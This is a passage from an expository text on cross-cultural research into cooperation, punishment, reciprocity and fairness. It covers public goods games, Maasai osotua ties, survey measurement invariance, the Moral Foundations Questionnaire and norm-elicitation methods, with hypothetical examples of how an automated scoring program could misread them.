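| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

The option to punish raised contributions in eleven of the sixteen cities and made no clear difference in the other five. It also changed the cities' ranking. Melbourne ranked last without punishment and eighth with it, while Muscat fell from fifth to thirteenth. A researcher who wanted a single cooperation score for each city would first have to choose a version of the game, and that choice would determine which students looked cooperative.

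Students in every city punished free riders by fairly similar amounts. In Boston, they spent an average of 0.96 tokens to punish a player who had contributed up to ten tokens less than they had, and 2.74 when the gap was larger. The cities differed far more in how students treated cooperators. Students in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham almost never punished anyone who had contributed more than they had, while students in some other cities punished cooperators as harshly as free riders.

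The cities with more antisocial punishment had lower contributions (rank correlation −0.90). Free riders in those cities also raised their contributions less after being punished. One possible reason is that low contributors have little to gain by giving more if they expect to be punished for high contributions too. Students in different cities may also differ in how ashamed they feel when punished.

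### Civic norms and the rule of law

Herrmann and colleagues compared the students' behaviour with two national indicators. The first comes from the World Values Survey, in which people rate how justifiable they find tax evasion, benefit fraud and dodging fares on public transport. Students punished free riders more, and cooperators less, in countries where people condemned these things more strongly. The second indicator combines many sources on how far people trust and obey the law, the police and the courts. A stronger rule of law was associated with less antisocial punishment but had no clear association with how much students punished free riders.

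The sixteen cities are in fifteen countries, so each country-level indicator can take at most fifteen values. The statistical tests treat every group of four students as an independent observation, which makes the link between country and behaviour look more certain than data from fifteen countries can justify.

Even if the link is real, cause and effect could run either way. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (2024) used a two-player game in which the researchers set how common cooperation was. They found more antisocial punishment when cooperation was more common, the opposite of the pattern across cities. They suggest that antisocial punishment may cause low cooperation in some cities, rather than result from it. That can't be the whole explanation, because students in the cities with the most antisocial punishment contributed less even in the first round,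 before anyone had been punished. They may have expected trouble or arrived with a different idea of how much a decent person contributes.

### Is it revenge?

Herrmann and colleagues thought revenge was a likely motive. A free rider who loses tokens may guess that a high contributor was responsible and hit back in the next round. When the cities were pooled, students who had just been punished then punished cooperators more.

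Suleiman and Samid (2021), in *Punishment Strategies across Societies*, analysed each city separately and found the revenge explanation less convincing. Among the eight cities with the most antisocial punishment, the link between receiving punishment and punishing cooperators was statistically significant only in Samara and Seoul. It was also significant in five cities where antisocial punishment was rare, including Boston. But Samara and Seoul had the largest samples of the first eight cities, with 152 and 84 students, and real effects are easier to detect in large samples. The estimates were in the direction expected from revenge in fifteen of the sixteen cities, so the non-significant result in Athens, with 44 students, is weak evidence against that explanation.

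Suleiman and Samid also ran their own experiment with 192 students at the University of Haifa in Israel. Some students played with the same three partners for six rounds. Others met new people in every round, so they could not get back at whoever had punished them. Antisocial punishment was about as common in both groups, although there should have been less of it among the strangers if it were mostly revenge. Students who had just been punished did not reliably punish cooperators more in either group.

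This is better evidence than the city-by-city comparison because the experimenters controlled who met whom, but it isn't decisive. The strangers played in only five sessions, a small statistical sample, and an angry player may punish whoever he plays with next, even if someone else angered him. The estimate for the strangers did point towards such displaced revenge, though chance could explain it.

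If revenge explains only part of the behaviour, the rest may come from people who punish in both directions. Suleiman and Samid sorted the 1,120 students by whom they punished:

| City | Nobody | Only free riders | Only cooperators | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 41% | 45% | 4% | 11% |
| Chengdu | 9% | 58% | 5% | 27% |
| Samara | 11% | 30% | 5% | 54% |
| Riyadh | 21% | 19% | 8% | 52% |
| Athens | 11% | 23% | 11% | 55% |
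| Muscat | 10% | 12% | 15% | 63% |
| All 16 cities | 18% | 40% | 7% | 35% |

Hardly anyone punished only cooperators. Suleiman and Samid call the people in the last column "norm-keepers", suggesting that they treat their own contribution as the right amount and punish anyone who gives more or less. If so, a norm against standing out would explain much of the punishment that looks antisocial. The Au and the Gnau, who refuse generous offers in the ultimatum game nearly as often as stingy ones, may have a related norm. But a student who disliked free riders and also took revenge on cooperators would be in the same column, so the table isn't enough to determine motive.

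A more formal analysis reached nearly the same division. Bruhin, Janizzi and Thöni (2020), in *Uncovering the heterogeneity behind cross-cultural variation in antisocial punishment*, set aside the 17.7 percent of students who never punished and used a statistical model to find two types among the rest. Of all students, 52.0 percent punished only free riders, and 30.3 percent punished both free riders and cooperators. The 2019 working paper of the same study, which did not separate out the non-punishers, also found some evidence of revenge, since students who had just been punished punished others more. In the working paper, groups made up entirely of students who punished both free riders and cooperators earned 15 tokens per player per round, compared with 25.5 in groups with no such students. Each player started every round with 20 tokens, so players in the first kind of group lost an average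 of 5 tokens per round.

Sylwester, Herrmann and Bryson (2013), in *Homo homini lupus?*, favour another explanation, competition for status. At the usual price, a player who spends one token to take three from a rival ends up poorer but two tokens further ahead of the rival. This predicts that antisocial punishment should vanish when punishing costs as much as it destroys, because the punisher then gains no ground. In one experiment they review, it did vanish at that price among Swiss participants. In another, with Dutch speakers, it still made up about a fifth of all punishment, and 13 percent even when punishing cost three times what it destroyed. Competition for status can't explain punishment at that highest price, because the punisher lost more than the rival did.

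Sylwester and colleagues keep the term "antisocial" because it is established, but point out that it is ethically loaded. They note that in twelve of the sixteen cities, students who received antisocial punishment did not clearly contribute less afterwards. Some punishers may even have meant to encourage the target to contribute more.

### Relying on people to punish each other

Suppose the villagers from the earlier example share an irrigation ditch, and the programmers let each household dock coins from any other household that doesn't do its share of the digging. The program adds up the docked coins and treats a high total as a sign of shirking. If the villagers behave like the students in Boston, this will work fairly well.

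Andrews estimated how a student's contribution affected the punishment she received, without comparing that contribution to the punisher's. In most cities each extra token slightly reduced the punishment, and giving more did not lead to more punishment in any city. But in Riyadh and Muscat there was no clear relationship. If the villagers behave like the students there, the docked coins will be almost useless for identifying who has been digging. A program that cut the payouts of the most heavily docked households would then be adding a second penalty to one that may have come from a quarrel.

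Mistakes in the penalties make the results worse. *The cost of noise* (2022) reports online public goods games in which the effect of punishment was partly random. Players punished more, and more of the punishment fell on cooperators, so contributions did not improve. Players lost money through both the punishment itself and the lower returns from the fund.

Herrmann and colleagues think their results suggest one reason why modern states discourage revenge and reserve punishment for courts and police. Suleiman and Samid are less sure that a central authority is necessary. They think groups could do without one if most members agreed on a minimum and a maximum contribution, since punishers would then have less to disagree about. They also found that much of punishment's effect came from the mere possibility of it. Students who contributed a lot raised their contributions most in the first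 round with punishment, before anyone could have been punished.

Before relying on sanctions, the programmers could at least dock coins for one season and not for another, and compare how much of the ditch gets dug. In five of the sixteen cities, such a trial would have shown no clear benefit. Coins are also a narrow measure of punishment, because villagers can gossip, refuse to lend a tool or stop inviting somebody to weddings, and the program would record none of this.

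### Even exchange and help according to need

If a family lends its neighbours a goat and gets a goat back the next year, the relationship is balanced like an account book. The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins called this balanced reciprocity. He contrasted it with generalised reciprocity, where people share without keeping track, and with negative reciprocity, where each side tries to gain at the other's expense.

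The Maasai, who herd cattle in East Africa, call this kind of even exchange *esile*, or debt. Aktipis, de Aguiar and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperation in an Uncertain World*, explain that a herder who receives an animal must later give back one at least as valuable. If he never does, the lender may forgive the debt but call him *Pasile* from then on, meaning someone whose debt the lender has forgiven. According to *Common knowledge promotes risk pooling in an experimental economic game* (2019), the name is a mild rebuke.

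The Maasai also have a relationship called *osotua* ("umbilical cord"), which works differently. Cronk (2007), in *The influence of cultural framing on play in the trust game*, interviewed ten Maasai men in Kenya about it and found that they agreed on almost everything. A man may ask his osotua partner for help only when he really needs it, and only for as much as he needs. The partner must give it if he can. The gift creates no debt, and it is wrong even to use the verb "to pay" about it. The relationship lasts for life and passes to the partners' children. If one partner is always worse off, all the gifts may go to him, and neither partner thinks anything has gone wrong.

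The gifts also do not have to be countable. One man told Cronk about an ancestor named Kimbai, whose two killers stopped for food and medicine at the house of a man they did not know, who was Kimbai's osotua partner. The partner's wife recognised Kimbai's belt on one of them, and the couple poisoned both killers. The family regards the poisoning as an osotua gift to Kimbai.

Keeping accounts is also out of place in many friendships elsewhere, so the problem osotua poses for a measure of balance isn't unique to the Maasai. The Maasai are a useful example because they have separate words for the two kinds of relationship, and everybody knows which rules apply to each.

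### The same game under another name

Cronk tested whether the idea of osotua changes how people play a trust game. In his version, two anonymous players each start with 100 Kenyan shillings, about a day's wage. The first player can give any part of his money to the second, and the experimenter triples the gift. The second player can then return as much of his total as he likes. If the first player gives 40 shillings, for example, the second receives 120 and has 220 in total. Researchers usually read the first gift as a measure of trust, since a player who expects nothing back would do better to keep his money.

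A hundred Maasai men played the game in fifty pairs. Half of the pairs received the ordinary instructions, and the other half heard one additional sentence, "This is an osotua game."

| | Ordinary instructions | With the osotua sentence |
|---|---|---|
| First player gives | 38.0% of his money | 30.8% of his money |
| First player expects back | 89.6 shillings | 64.0 shillings |
| Second player returns | 32.5% of what he has | 25.5% of what he has |

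Cronk thinks the osotua sentence led players to think about need. He rejects the usual interpretation of such figures, which would be that the Maasai trust each other less when somebody mentions one of their most solemn relationships. With the ordinary instructions, players who gave more expected more back, as an investor would. With the osotua sentence, that link was much weaker, and second players returned a larger share to partners who had given less. If Cronk is right, a small gift would suggest that the giver had little to spare, and a partner with plenty would respond by helping him.

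The evidence is suggestive but thin. Each condition had only 25 pairs, and the first 25 men to arrive each day got the ordinary instructions, so early and late arrivals may have differed in some other way. Cronk also used one-tailed tests, which test for a change in only one direction and so reach significance more easily. With ordinary two-tailed tests, the drop in giving is barely significant when both players' transfers are analyzed together, and not significant for either player separately. The link between small gifts and large returns, which matters most for Cronk's interpretation, is still significant with two-tailed tests.

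Other experiments with labels give mixed results. Lightner, Barclay and Hagen (2017), in *Radical framing effects in the ultimatum game*, observe that many studies added only a brief label, and that people often played much as they would have without it. But Gerkey's *Cooperation in Context* reports that describing a public goods game in terms of local collectives changed the link between what players contributed and what they expected from others. The study took place in Kamchatka, in the Russian Far East, where people fish and herd in collectives that date from the end of the Soviet Union. Sometimes players supply the label themselves. Cronk recalls that Orma players in Kenya recognised the public goods game as *harambee*, the local word for raising money for a shared project such as a school.

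Baumard and Sperber's worry that players may have different situations in mind when they play the same game therefore also applies within one society. The Maasai men in both halves of Cronk's experiment shared a culture and played for the same amount of money, and if his result holds up, a single sentence was enough to change what the score measured.

### Two ways to keep a herd alive

Aktipis and colleagues used a computer simulation to compare need-based gifts like osotua with debts like esile. Each run had two herders, who each started with 70 animals and needed at least 64 to feed a family. The herds grew by about 3.4 percent a year on average, and drought or disease sometimes killed part of a herd.

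Under the need-based rule, a herder whose herd fell below 64 animals asked for enough to get back to 64, and his partner gave what he could without letting his own herd fall below 64. Under the debt rule, a herder asked at the same point, but his partner refused if an earlier debt was still unpaid and never lent beyond a credit limit. Borrowers repaid when they had animals to spare.

Pairs of herders who followed the need-based rule kept their herds alive longer than pairs who kept accounts, and both did better than herders who never exchanged animals. Wealth was also more equal under the need-based rule, with a Gini coefficient of 0.42, compared with 0.52 under account-keeping and 0.58 without any exchange. The advantage was largest when disasters struck in 5 to 10 percent of years, or when they killed 20 to 30 percent of a herd. The choice of rule made no difference to survival in very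 mild conditions, where everyone survived, or in very harsh ones, where nobody did.

The rules partly guarantee this outcome. A herder who keeps accounts will sometimes refuse to help a partner he could easily save, and the partner may lose his herd as a result. The need-based rule's advantage over debts also depends on people following it. The advantage disappeared when herders gave less than about 80 percent of the time that they were able to, and neither kind of exchange then did consistently better than no exchange.

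Aktipis and colleagues argue that helping according to need has the advantage when neither person can tell who will be in trouble next, as with drought. But if shortages are predictable, with one person always running short on Tuesdays and the other on Fridays, the two can trade favours and keep a tally without difficulty.

### A ledger for an osotua tie

Now suppose that a program monitors relationships between herders and scores them for balance. Its designers come from a place where balance means even exchange, so they use

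$$E = 1 - \frac{|g_S - g_L|}{g_S + g_L}$$

where $g_S$ and $g_L$ are the numbers of animals that two herders, Saitoti and Leboo, have given each other. The score is 1 if they have given equal amounts and 0 if all the gifts have gone one way. Saitoti and Leboo are osotua partners, and as in the simulation each needs 64 animals.

| Year | Saitoti has | Leboo has | Gift | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
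| 1 | 54 | 95 | Leboo gives 10 | 64 and 85 |
| 3 | 58 | 90 | Leboo gives 6 | 64 and 84 |
| 6 | 60 | 100 | Leboo gives 4 | 64 and 96 |
| 8 | 72 | 61 | Saitoti gives 3 | 69 and 64 |

Each man asked only when he was short, received exactly what he needed and kept his herd. By the standards of osotua, the relationship is nearly ideal. But the program scores it 0 for the first seven years and 1 − 17/23, or about 0.26, after the eighth.

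If the program is also an automated controller with a target of 1, it will order Saitoti to hand over the 17 animals it counts as his debt. That leaves him with 52, which is too few to live on, and Leboo with 81. Under the rules of osotua, Saitoti can then ask Leboo for 12 of them back, and Leboo has to agree, which the program will record as a new imbalance.

Lowering the target to 0.26 wouldn't help, because a low score doesn't mean an osotua tie is healthy either. If Leboo were greedy and kept asking for animals he didn't need, the gifts could be just as lopsided. A better score would be the share of genuine requests that a partner met when he was able to, which is four out of four here. To calculate it, the program would need the size of both herds at the time of every request, as well as a record of who gave what to whom.

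It would also need to recognise different offences. Someone who doesn't repay is cheating under esile but not under osotua, where cheating means asking without need or refusing when able to give. Osotua cheats are easiest to catch when wealth is visible, as cattle usually are. Aktipis and colleagues report that apparent and actual herd sizes are almost perfectly correlated among 183 Mukogodo Maasai, even though herders could make themselves look poorer by leaving animals in a friend's herd. Money in a bank account is easier to hide, and Claessens and colleagues (2021) found that need-based systems are more vulnerable to cheating when people can conceal what they have.

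### Balance as harmony

People also speak of a balanced life or a harmonious family without implying any exchange. The World Happiness Report's *Insights from the First Global Survey of Balance and Harmony* (2022) defines balance as proportion or equilibrium among the parts of something. In harmony, the parts also complement each other and form a whole that people like. A work team with the right mix of skills may be balanced, but it isn't harmonious if its members can't stand each other.

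The data come from the 2020 Gallup World Poll. Scholars began developing the questions at a meeting in Kyoto in 2019, partly because they thought earlier research on happiness relied too heavily on Western ideas. Gallup asked people whether "the various aspects of your life are in balance" and whether they felt at peace with their life. It also asked whether they had felt calm for much of the previous day, whether they would prefer a calm life or an exciting one, and whether people should focus more on taking care of themselves or of others.

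The ten countries that score highest on the first question are all European, which would probably surprise a reader who thinks of balance as an Eastern ideal. Finland and Malta lead, with 90.4 percent of people in each saying that their lives are in balance, followed by Switzerland with 88.7 and Romania with 88.3. The lowest figures are 20.2 percent in Zimbabwe, 32.1 in Mali and 39.1 in Lebanon.

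These figures show how many people say they have balance, not how much they value it. Someone who cares deeply about balance may be slower to say they have it. Poverty and political crisis probably explain much of the gap between Finland and Zimbabwe, but people in different countries may also have different standards for calling a life balanced, and survey researchers have ways to correct for those differences. A fund that paid out more wherever people reported less balance might in effect be paying places for being poor. That could be a good policy, but it wouldn't require a question about balance.

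People may also associate these words with different things. *Lay Definitions of Happiness across Nations* (2016) asked people to define happiness in their own words. Among the psychological definitions, harmony was the most common in every country except Croatia, with shares from 26 percent in Mexico to 57 percent in Hungary. In Italy, Brazil and India, many of these answers were about inner peace. Norwegians and Hungarians were the most likely to mention balance, meaning things like emotional stability and a good fit between the parts of their lives.

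All of this concerns harmony within one person. *Mental Balance in 116 Nations* (2022) describes two other levels, harmony in relationships with other people and harmony with nature or something spiritual. The Gallup question about balance doesn't distinguish between these levels, and a person can easily say yes while thinking only of her job, health and sleep. A program that used the share of people who say yes as its score for social harmony could reach its target in a town where everyone was content with their own life but half the neighbours weren't speaking to each other.

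## Testing whether scores can be compared, and correcting them

When 90 percent of Finns and 20 percent of Zimbabweans call their lives balanced, researchers have to work out how much of the gap reflects differences in their lives and how much reflects differences in how they answer questions. Questions about fairness raise the same problem. Statisticians can detect some differences in how people answer and have several ways to correct for them, but every correction depends on an assumption that the answers alone can't confirm.

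### Intercepts and loadings

Psychologists usually break an answer on a questionnaire into parts:

$$\text{answer} = \text{intercept} + \text{loading} \times \text{trait} + \text{error}$$

The trait is what the researcher wants to measure, such as how much a person cares about fairness. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they estimate it from answers to several questions or statements, called items. The loading is how much the answer rises when the trait rises by one unit. The intercept is the expected answer from someone whose trait is zero. It includes anything that raises or lowers a whole group's answers regardless of the trait, such as a custom of agreeing politely with interviewers. The error covers moods, misreadings and other accidents.

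Measurement invariance means that each item relates to the trait in the same way in every group. Researchers test for it in stages. At the configural level, the same items measure the same traits in every group. At the metric level, the loadings are also equal, so researchers can compare how the trait relates to other things, such as whether older people care more about fairness in both places. At the scalar level, the intercepts are equal too. Researchers need this level to treat a gap between two groups' average answers as a difference in the trait. A configural failure suggests that the concept may not apply in every group, while a metric or scalar failure means that the scale works differently across groups. Researchers can't use these tests to decide what the target should be.

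Suppose people in a hill town and a port rate three statements about fairness from 1 to 5. The two towns care equally about fairness, with an average trait of 2 in each, and every loading is 0.8. But in the port, the first statement's translation echoes a proverb that children learn at school, which raises the statement's intercept from 1.5 to 2.3.

| Statement | Average in the hill town | Average in the port |
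|---|---|---|
| First | 1.5 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.1 | 2.3 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.9 |
| Second | 1.5 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.1 | 1.5 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.1 |
| Third | 1.5 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.1 | 1.5 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.1 |
| All three | 3.10 | 3.37 |

People in the port appear to care more about fairness, but the whole gap comes from a proverb. A researcher can catch this because answers to the first statement don't fit the pattern of the other two. She fits a model that forces the intercepts to be equal in both towns and checks how much worse it describes the answers than a model that lets them differ.

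If people in the port agreed more readily with all three statements, every average there would be 3.9. She would see the same averages if the intercepts were equal and the port's average trait were 3, since 1.5 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.9. No invariance test can distinguish these cases, because the tests compare items with each other and so miss a shift that affects all the items alike.

Researchers seldom run even the available tests. In *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science*, Maassen, D'Urso and colleagues found that psychologists had tested for invariance in only 4 percent of 929 published comparisons. Maassen and colleagues ran 174 tests themselves and found scalar invariance in 26 percent of them.

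### The Moral Foundations Questionnaire

Researchers have tested whether scores can be compared across cultures on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, one of the most widely used measures of moral concerns. It is based on moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004. The theory holds that people everywhere have a few basic moral intuitions that their cultures develop in different ways. The original list was care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The questionnaire measures each of them by asking people how relevant various considerations are to their moral judgments and how far they agree with various moral statements.

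The questionnaire's developers refined its items mostly on white visitors to their own website. *Operationalising Moral Foundations Theory*, a set of university lecture notes, reviews tests that others ran elsewhere. In one, Kathryn Iurino and Gerard Saucier gave a 20-item version to students in 27 countries. They divided the countries into three sets of nine, to repair the model on one set and try it on the next. In every country in the first set, the five-trait model produced a correlation above 1 between two of the traits, which is impossible and usually means that the model has more traits than the answers support. Iurino and Saucier then used the answers to guide which items they assigned to each trait. The repaired model ran in six countries in the second set but only two in the third.

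The short version, the fixed order of the items and the modest samples may all have contributed to the failure. But other questionnaires did better with the same students. One of them, on general beliefs about how the world works, was developed by an international team from the start.

Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz (2019), in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory*, reached a more favourable result with 30 societies. They found the same five traits in WEIRD and non-WEIRD societies, but the loadings differed, so the questionnaire passed at the configural level and failed at the metric one. Sorting societies into only two groups makes the test easier to pass, because a model can fit the combined answers of many countries and still fail in some of them.

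Although the two studies seem to contradict each other, neither supports comparing national averages. For this reason, the 2026 review *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* advises against comparing averages on the questionnaire across cultures, though it finds the questionnaire satisfactory within some countries, including Japan and Russia.

### Splitting fairness in two

In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the questionnaire from new items. Their main change to the theory was to replace fairness with two foundations. Equality is the intuition that people should get equal treatment and equal outcomes, and proportionality is the intuition that rewards should match merit or contribution. An egalitarian and a meritocrat could both score high on the old fairness scale because both care about fairness, even though they disagree about what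 it requires.

In the first stage of the work, Atari and colleagues gave the old questionnaire and a pool of draft items to 494 Americans and 346 Indians. The two groups had almost the same average on the old fairness scale, 3.59 and 3.56, but this hid a difference in their views on equal earnings. When they rated the idea that the world would be better if everyone earned the same, the Americans averaged 2.43 out of 5 and the Indians 3.40.

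The Indian participants also agreed more with the statement that it is unfair to give some people more just so that everyone ends up equal (3.35 against 2.87), so it would be hasty to conclude that Indians are more egalitarian. They averaged higher on 28 of the 32 draft items that the researchers had labelled as equality or proportionality. Many of them may value both principles more, or they may have been readier to say that a statement described them, which would shift nearly all the intercepts.

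After cutting items in three rounds, Atari and colleagues tested the new questionnaire on 3,902 people in 19 countries, about 205 in each. They matched each sample to the national population by age and gender, and aimed for a spread of political views. The final version has 36 items, six for each foundation. The reliability of its scales, meaning how consistently the items in each scale measure the same thing, ranged from 0.73 for purity in Japan to 0.95 for equality in Switzerland, where 1 would be perfect. The old fairness scale's reliability was 0.64 among the Americans and Indians, by a somewhat stricter formula.

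Equality and proportionality were largely separate, with an average correlation of 0.21, so knowing how much someone cares about equality tells us little about how much they care about merit. The correlation ranged from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. Atari and colleagues report that the two values were more separate in societies culturally closer to the United States, but that estimate (0.40, with a standard error of 0.32) is too uncertain to rely on. The overall separation is much better supported, and it matters for the village fund because a program with a single "fairness" score could raise that score by paying everyone the same or by paying people for their work. The score would not show which the villagers wanted.

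### Whether the tests are too strict

Some researchers think invariance tests lead people to reject good measures. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Invariance?*, attribute many failed tests to the arithmetic of scales with fixed ends. When nearly everyone in a country picks the top answer, the answers vary too little for the items to correlate strongly with each other.

Two yes-or-no questions can show the effect. If 50 percent of people in one country say yes to the first question and 65 percent to the second, the highest possible correlation between the answers is 0.73. If the figures in another country are 80 and 95 percent, the highest possible correlation is 0.46. The loadings would probably differ between these countries even if everyone understood both questions the same way.

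In *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel (2016) had already argued that researchers should instead judge a measure by its "external linkages", meaning whether it correlates with the things theory says it should. On this view, if a fairness score predicts lower corruption and more support for welfare, as expected, inconsistencies between its items don't matter much.

In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) made three objections to the argument of Welzel and colleagues. First, Welzel and colleagues treat an index like a basket of groceries, whose total price is meaningful even if the prices of bread and soap don't move together, but they give too little reason to think of values this way. Second, versions of the statistical model designed for ordered answer categories can handle answers that bunch at one end. Third,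 checking a measure against outside facts already assumes that its scores are comparable.

The last objection is the most damaging. Suppose schooling teaches people to avoid extreme answers, and richer countries have more schooling. Fairness scores will then fall as national income rises, even if people care about fairness equally everywhere. A researcher whose theory predicted this fall would take it as proof that her measure works. Fischer, Karl and colleagues make the same general point in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias* (2023), although they agree with Welzel and colleagues that a narrow use of the standard test can mislead. In their reply, *Against the Mainstream* (2023), Welzel and colleagues restate the arithmetical argument and point out that their own index of values predicts other things well.

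Kusano and colleagues reopened the argument in *The mismeasure of culture* (2025). They traced invariance testing to worries about fairness in high-stakes selection of individuals, and considered it rarely appropriate for comparing whole societies. A commentary, *The mismeasure of comparability*, responded with a simulation in which shifted intercepts made correlations between countries weaker and less stable overall. The shifts also inflated the correlations when the bias ran in the same direction as the trait, and suppressed them when it ran the other way.

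Welzel and colleagues are probably right that a failed test is poor evidence of a cultural misunderstanding. *A Causal Framework for the Comparability of Latent Variables* (2024) argues that the usual test gives no information about why invariance fails, and Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2023), in *Why full, partial, or approximate measurement invariance are not a prerequisite*, deny that meaningful comparisons require invariance. But while a scholar testing whether two things are correlated across sixty countries can tolerate a good deal of error in each country's score, an automated controller that pays a town according to its score cannot, because an intercept that is off by 0.8 changes the payment directly. The controller's use of scores is much closer to selecting individuals, where even Kusano and colleagues think the strict standard has a place.

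### Approximate invariance and alignment

Exactly equal intercepts are very unlikely across many countries. Approximate invariance allows each intercept to differ slightly between groups. The researcher decides in advance how much difference to allow, then checks whether the model fits. Rudnev, Vauclair and colleagues (2020), in *Measurement invariance of the moral vitalism scale across 28 cultural groups*, tried this on a short measure of the belief that good and evil are real forces. Exact tests gave marginal support for equal loadings on some of the items, while the approximate method supported comparing averages. Small differences can still add up if they are all in the same direction, and the result depends partly on how much difference the researcher allowed.

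Atari and colleagues used a related method called alignment, which the statisticians Tihomir Asparouhov and Bengt Muthén developed. It searches for group averages that let most items agree across groups and limit disagreement to a few items.

1. The researcher fits the model in all groups at once without requiring anything to be equal except which items go with which trait. She provisionally sets the trait's average to 0 and its standard deviation to 1 in every group. This gives each item a provisional loading $\lambda^0$ and intercept $\nu^0$ in each group.
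2. She lets each group $g$ have its own average $m_g$ and standard deviation $s_g$. Changing these changes the loadings and intercepts but leaves the fit exactly as it was:

$$\lambda_g = \frac{\lambda_g^0}{s_g}, \qquad \nu_g = \nu_g^0 - m_g\frac{\lambda_g^0}{s_g}$$

3. A computer searches for the averages and standard deviations that make the loadings and intercepts as similar as possible across groups. The penalty for each remaining difference is roughly its square root, so one large difference costs less than several medium ones.
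4. The researcher counts the loadings and intercepts that still differ clearly. A common rule accepts up to 25 percent.

In the example of the two towns, the port's answers to the three statements are higher by 0.8, 0 and 0. If both towns care equally about fairness, the penalty is √0.8, or 0.89. If the average gap of 0.27 is instead attributed to greater concern in the port, the unexplained differences are 0.53, −0.27 and −0.27, and the penalty rises to about 1.76. Alignment chooses the smaller penalty and so correctly finds no difference in the trait. It works here because the proverb affected only one of the three statements. If the proverb had affected two, alignment would have found a difference that doesn't exist.

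With six items in 19 countries, each foundation has 114 intercepts. For proportionality, 13 of them (11.4 percent) differed clearly, and for equality 25 did (21.9 percent), which is just under the limit. Purity failed, with 39.5 percent. Atari and colleagues conclude that researchers can compare averages on every foundation except purity. A few of those averages show why some doubt remains:

| Country | Equality | Proportionality | Difference |
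|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 3.56 | 4.37 | 0.81 |
| Switzerland | 3.27 | 3.84 | 0.57 |
| Nigeria | 2.90 | 4.14 | 1.24 |
| New Zealand | 2.61 | 3.61 | 1.00 |
| Japan | 2.27 | 3.14 | 0.87 |

Egypt has the highest average of all 19 countries on both foundations, and Japan has the lowest. Egypt also ranks highest on care, loyalty and purity, and Japan ranks lowest on care, loyalty and authority. Egyptians may feel more strongly about nearly every kind of morality. But the pattern would also appear if Egyptians tended to choose high numbers and Japanese people tended to choose middling ones, and alignment can't remove a shift that affects all the items.

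Subtracting one score from the other cancels any shift common to both. By that measure, Egypt and Japan are nearly identical, and Switzerland and Nigeria are furthest apart. For the village fund, which has to weigh equal pay against pay for work, the difference is probably more useful than either score alone. But it isn't a target, because people score higher on proportionality in all 19 countries, and some of that must come from the wording. Several of the equality items call for everyone to have the same income, which is a lot to agree to.

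### Anchoring vignettes

A researcher can measure how people use a scale by having everyone rate the same imaginary cases, which political scientists and health researchers call anchoring vignettes. King, Murray and colleagues set out the method in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (2004). When they asked people how much say they had in government, Chinese respondents claimed more than Mexican ones, although Mexican voters had recently removed a party that had ruled for seventy years. Respondents also rated how much say imaginary people had, such as a man without clean water who can't vote and suffers in silence. When the researchers compared respondents' answers about themselves with their ratings of the imaginary people, the order of the two countries reversed.

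Suppose two farmers, Dalia and Tomas, rate from 1 to 5 how well their villages' water systems supply them. They also rate the water supply of two invented farmers. The first gets water one day in ten, and the second gets it every other day.

| | Own supply | One day in ten | Every other day | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalia | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Tomas | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

1. Each farmer's answers put the invented cases in order.
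2. The researcher finds where the farmer's own supply falls among them. A position of 1 means below the worse case, 2 level with it, 3 between the two cases, 4 level with the better case and 5 above it.
3. She compares the positions and ignores the original numbers.

Dalia is better off than Tomas, even though he gives the higher rating. She rates strictly, giving only a 2 to water that comes every other day, and she rates her own supply above that. Unlike alignment, this method can correct for a person who rates everything high or low.

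The method assumes that each person judges the stories by the same standard they use for themselves, and that everyone understands the stories in the same way. Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and colleagues tested both assumptions on older people in a single country, England, in *Slipping Anchor?* (2011). Their main tests rejected both for questions about mental and physical abilities.

The requirement that respondents understand a vignette in the same way is especially problematic for fairness. If a story describes a herder who gives ten animals and gets none back, someone who expects exchanges to balance would see exploitation, while a Maasai herder would see a healthy *osotua* tie if the partner was in need. If the two rate the story differently, they disagree about what is fair, but a researcher who used the story as an anchor would treat that disagreement as a difference in how they use the scale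 and remove it from the scores. Vignettes are safer for largely factual questions, such as how much water someone gets, than for questions about how much they ought to get.

### Paying people to identify the norm

Researchers who want to know what a community expects can ask people about that instead of about their own values. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013), Krupka and Weber introduced a way to do this with a financial incentive. Participants read about someone facing a choice and rate how socially appropriate each possible action would be. They earn a bonus if their rating matches the most common one in their group. A person who wants the bonus should therefore report what she thinks others consider appropriate, even if she disagrees.

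Applied to the village fund, the method would run as follows.

1. The researcher describes two divisions of the 1,200 coins, an equal amount per household and an equal amount per person.
2. Ten villagers privately rate each division as very inappropriate, somewhat inappropriate, somewhat appropriate or very appropriate.
3. She picks one division at random and pays a bonus to everyone who gave it the most common rating.
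4. She converts the ratings to −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1 and averages them.

| Division | Very inappropriate | Somewhat inappropriate | Somewhat appropriate | Very appropriate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per household | 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | −0.20 |
| Per person | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 0.67 |

These villagers have a fairly clear norm in favour of dividing by person. The programmers of the fund would have learned this before paying out any money.

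Krupka and Weber tried the method on two versions of the dictator game that have the same possible outcomes. In one, the dictator starts with ten dollars and the other player with nothing. In the other, each starts with five dollars, and the dictator can give money or take it. Participants rated taking the other player's five dollars as less appropriate than keeping all ten, though both leave the dictator with everything. When other people played the two versions, their behaviour differed in the direction the ratings predicted. This is good evidence that the ratings measure something that guides behaviour, at least among American students.

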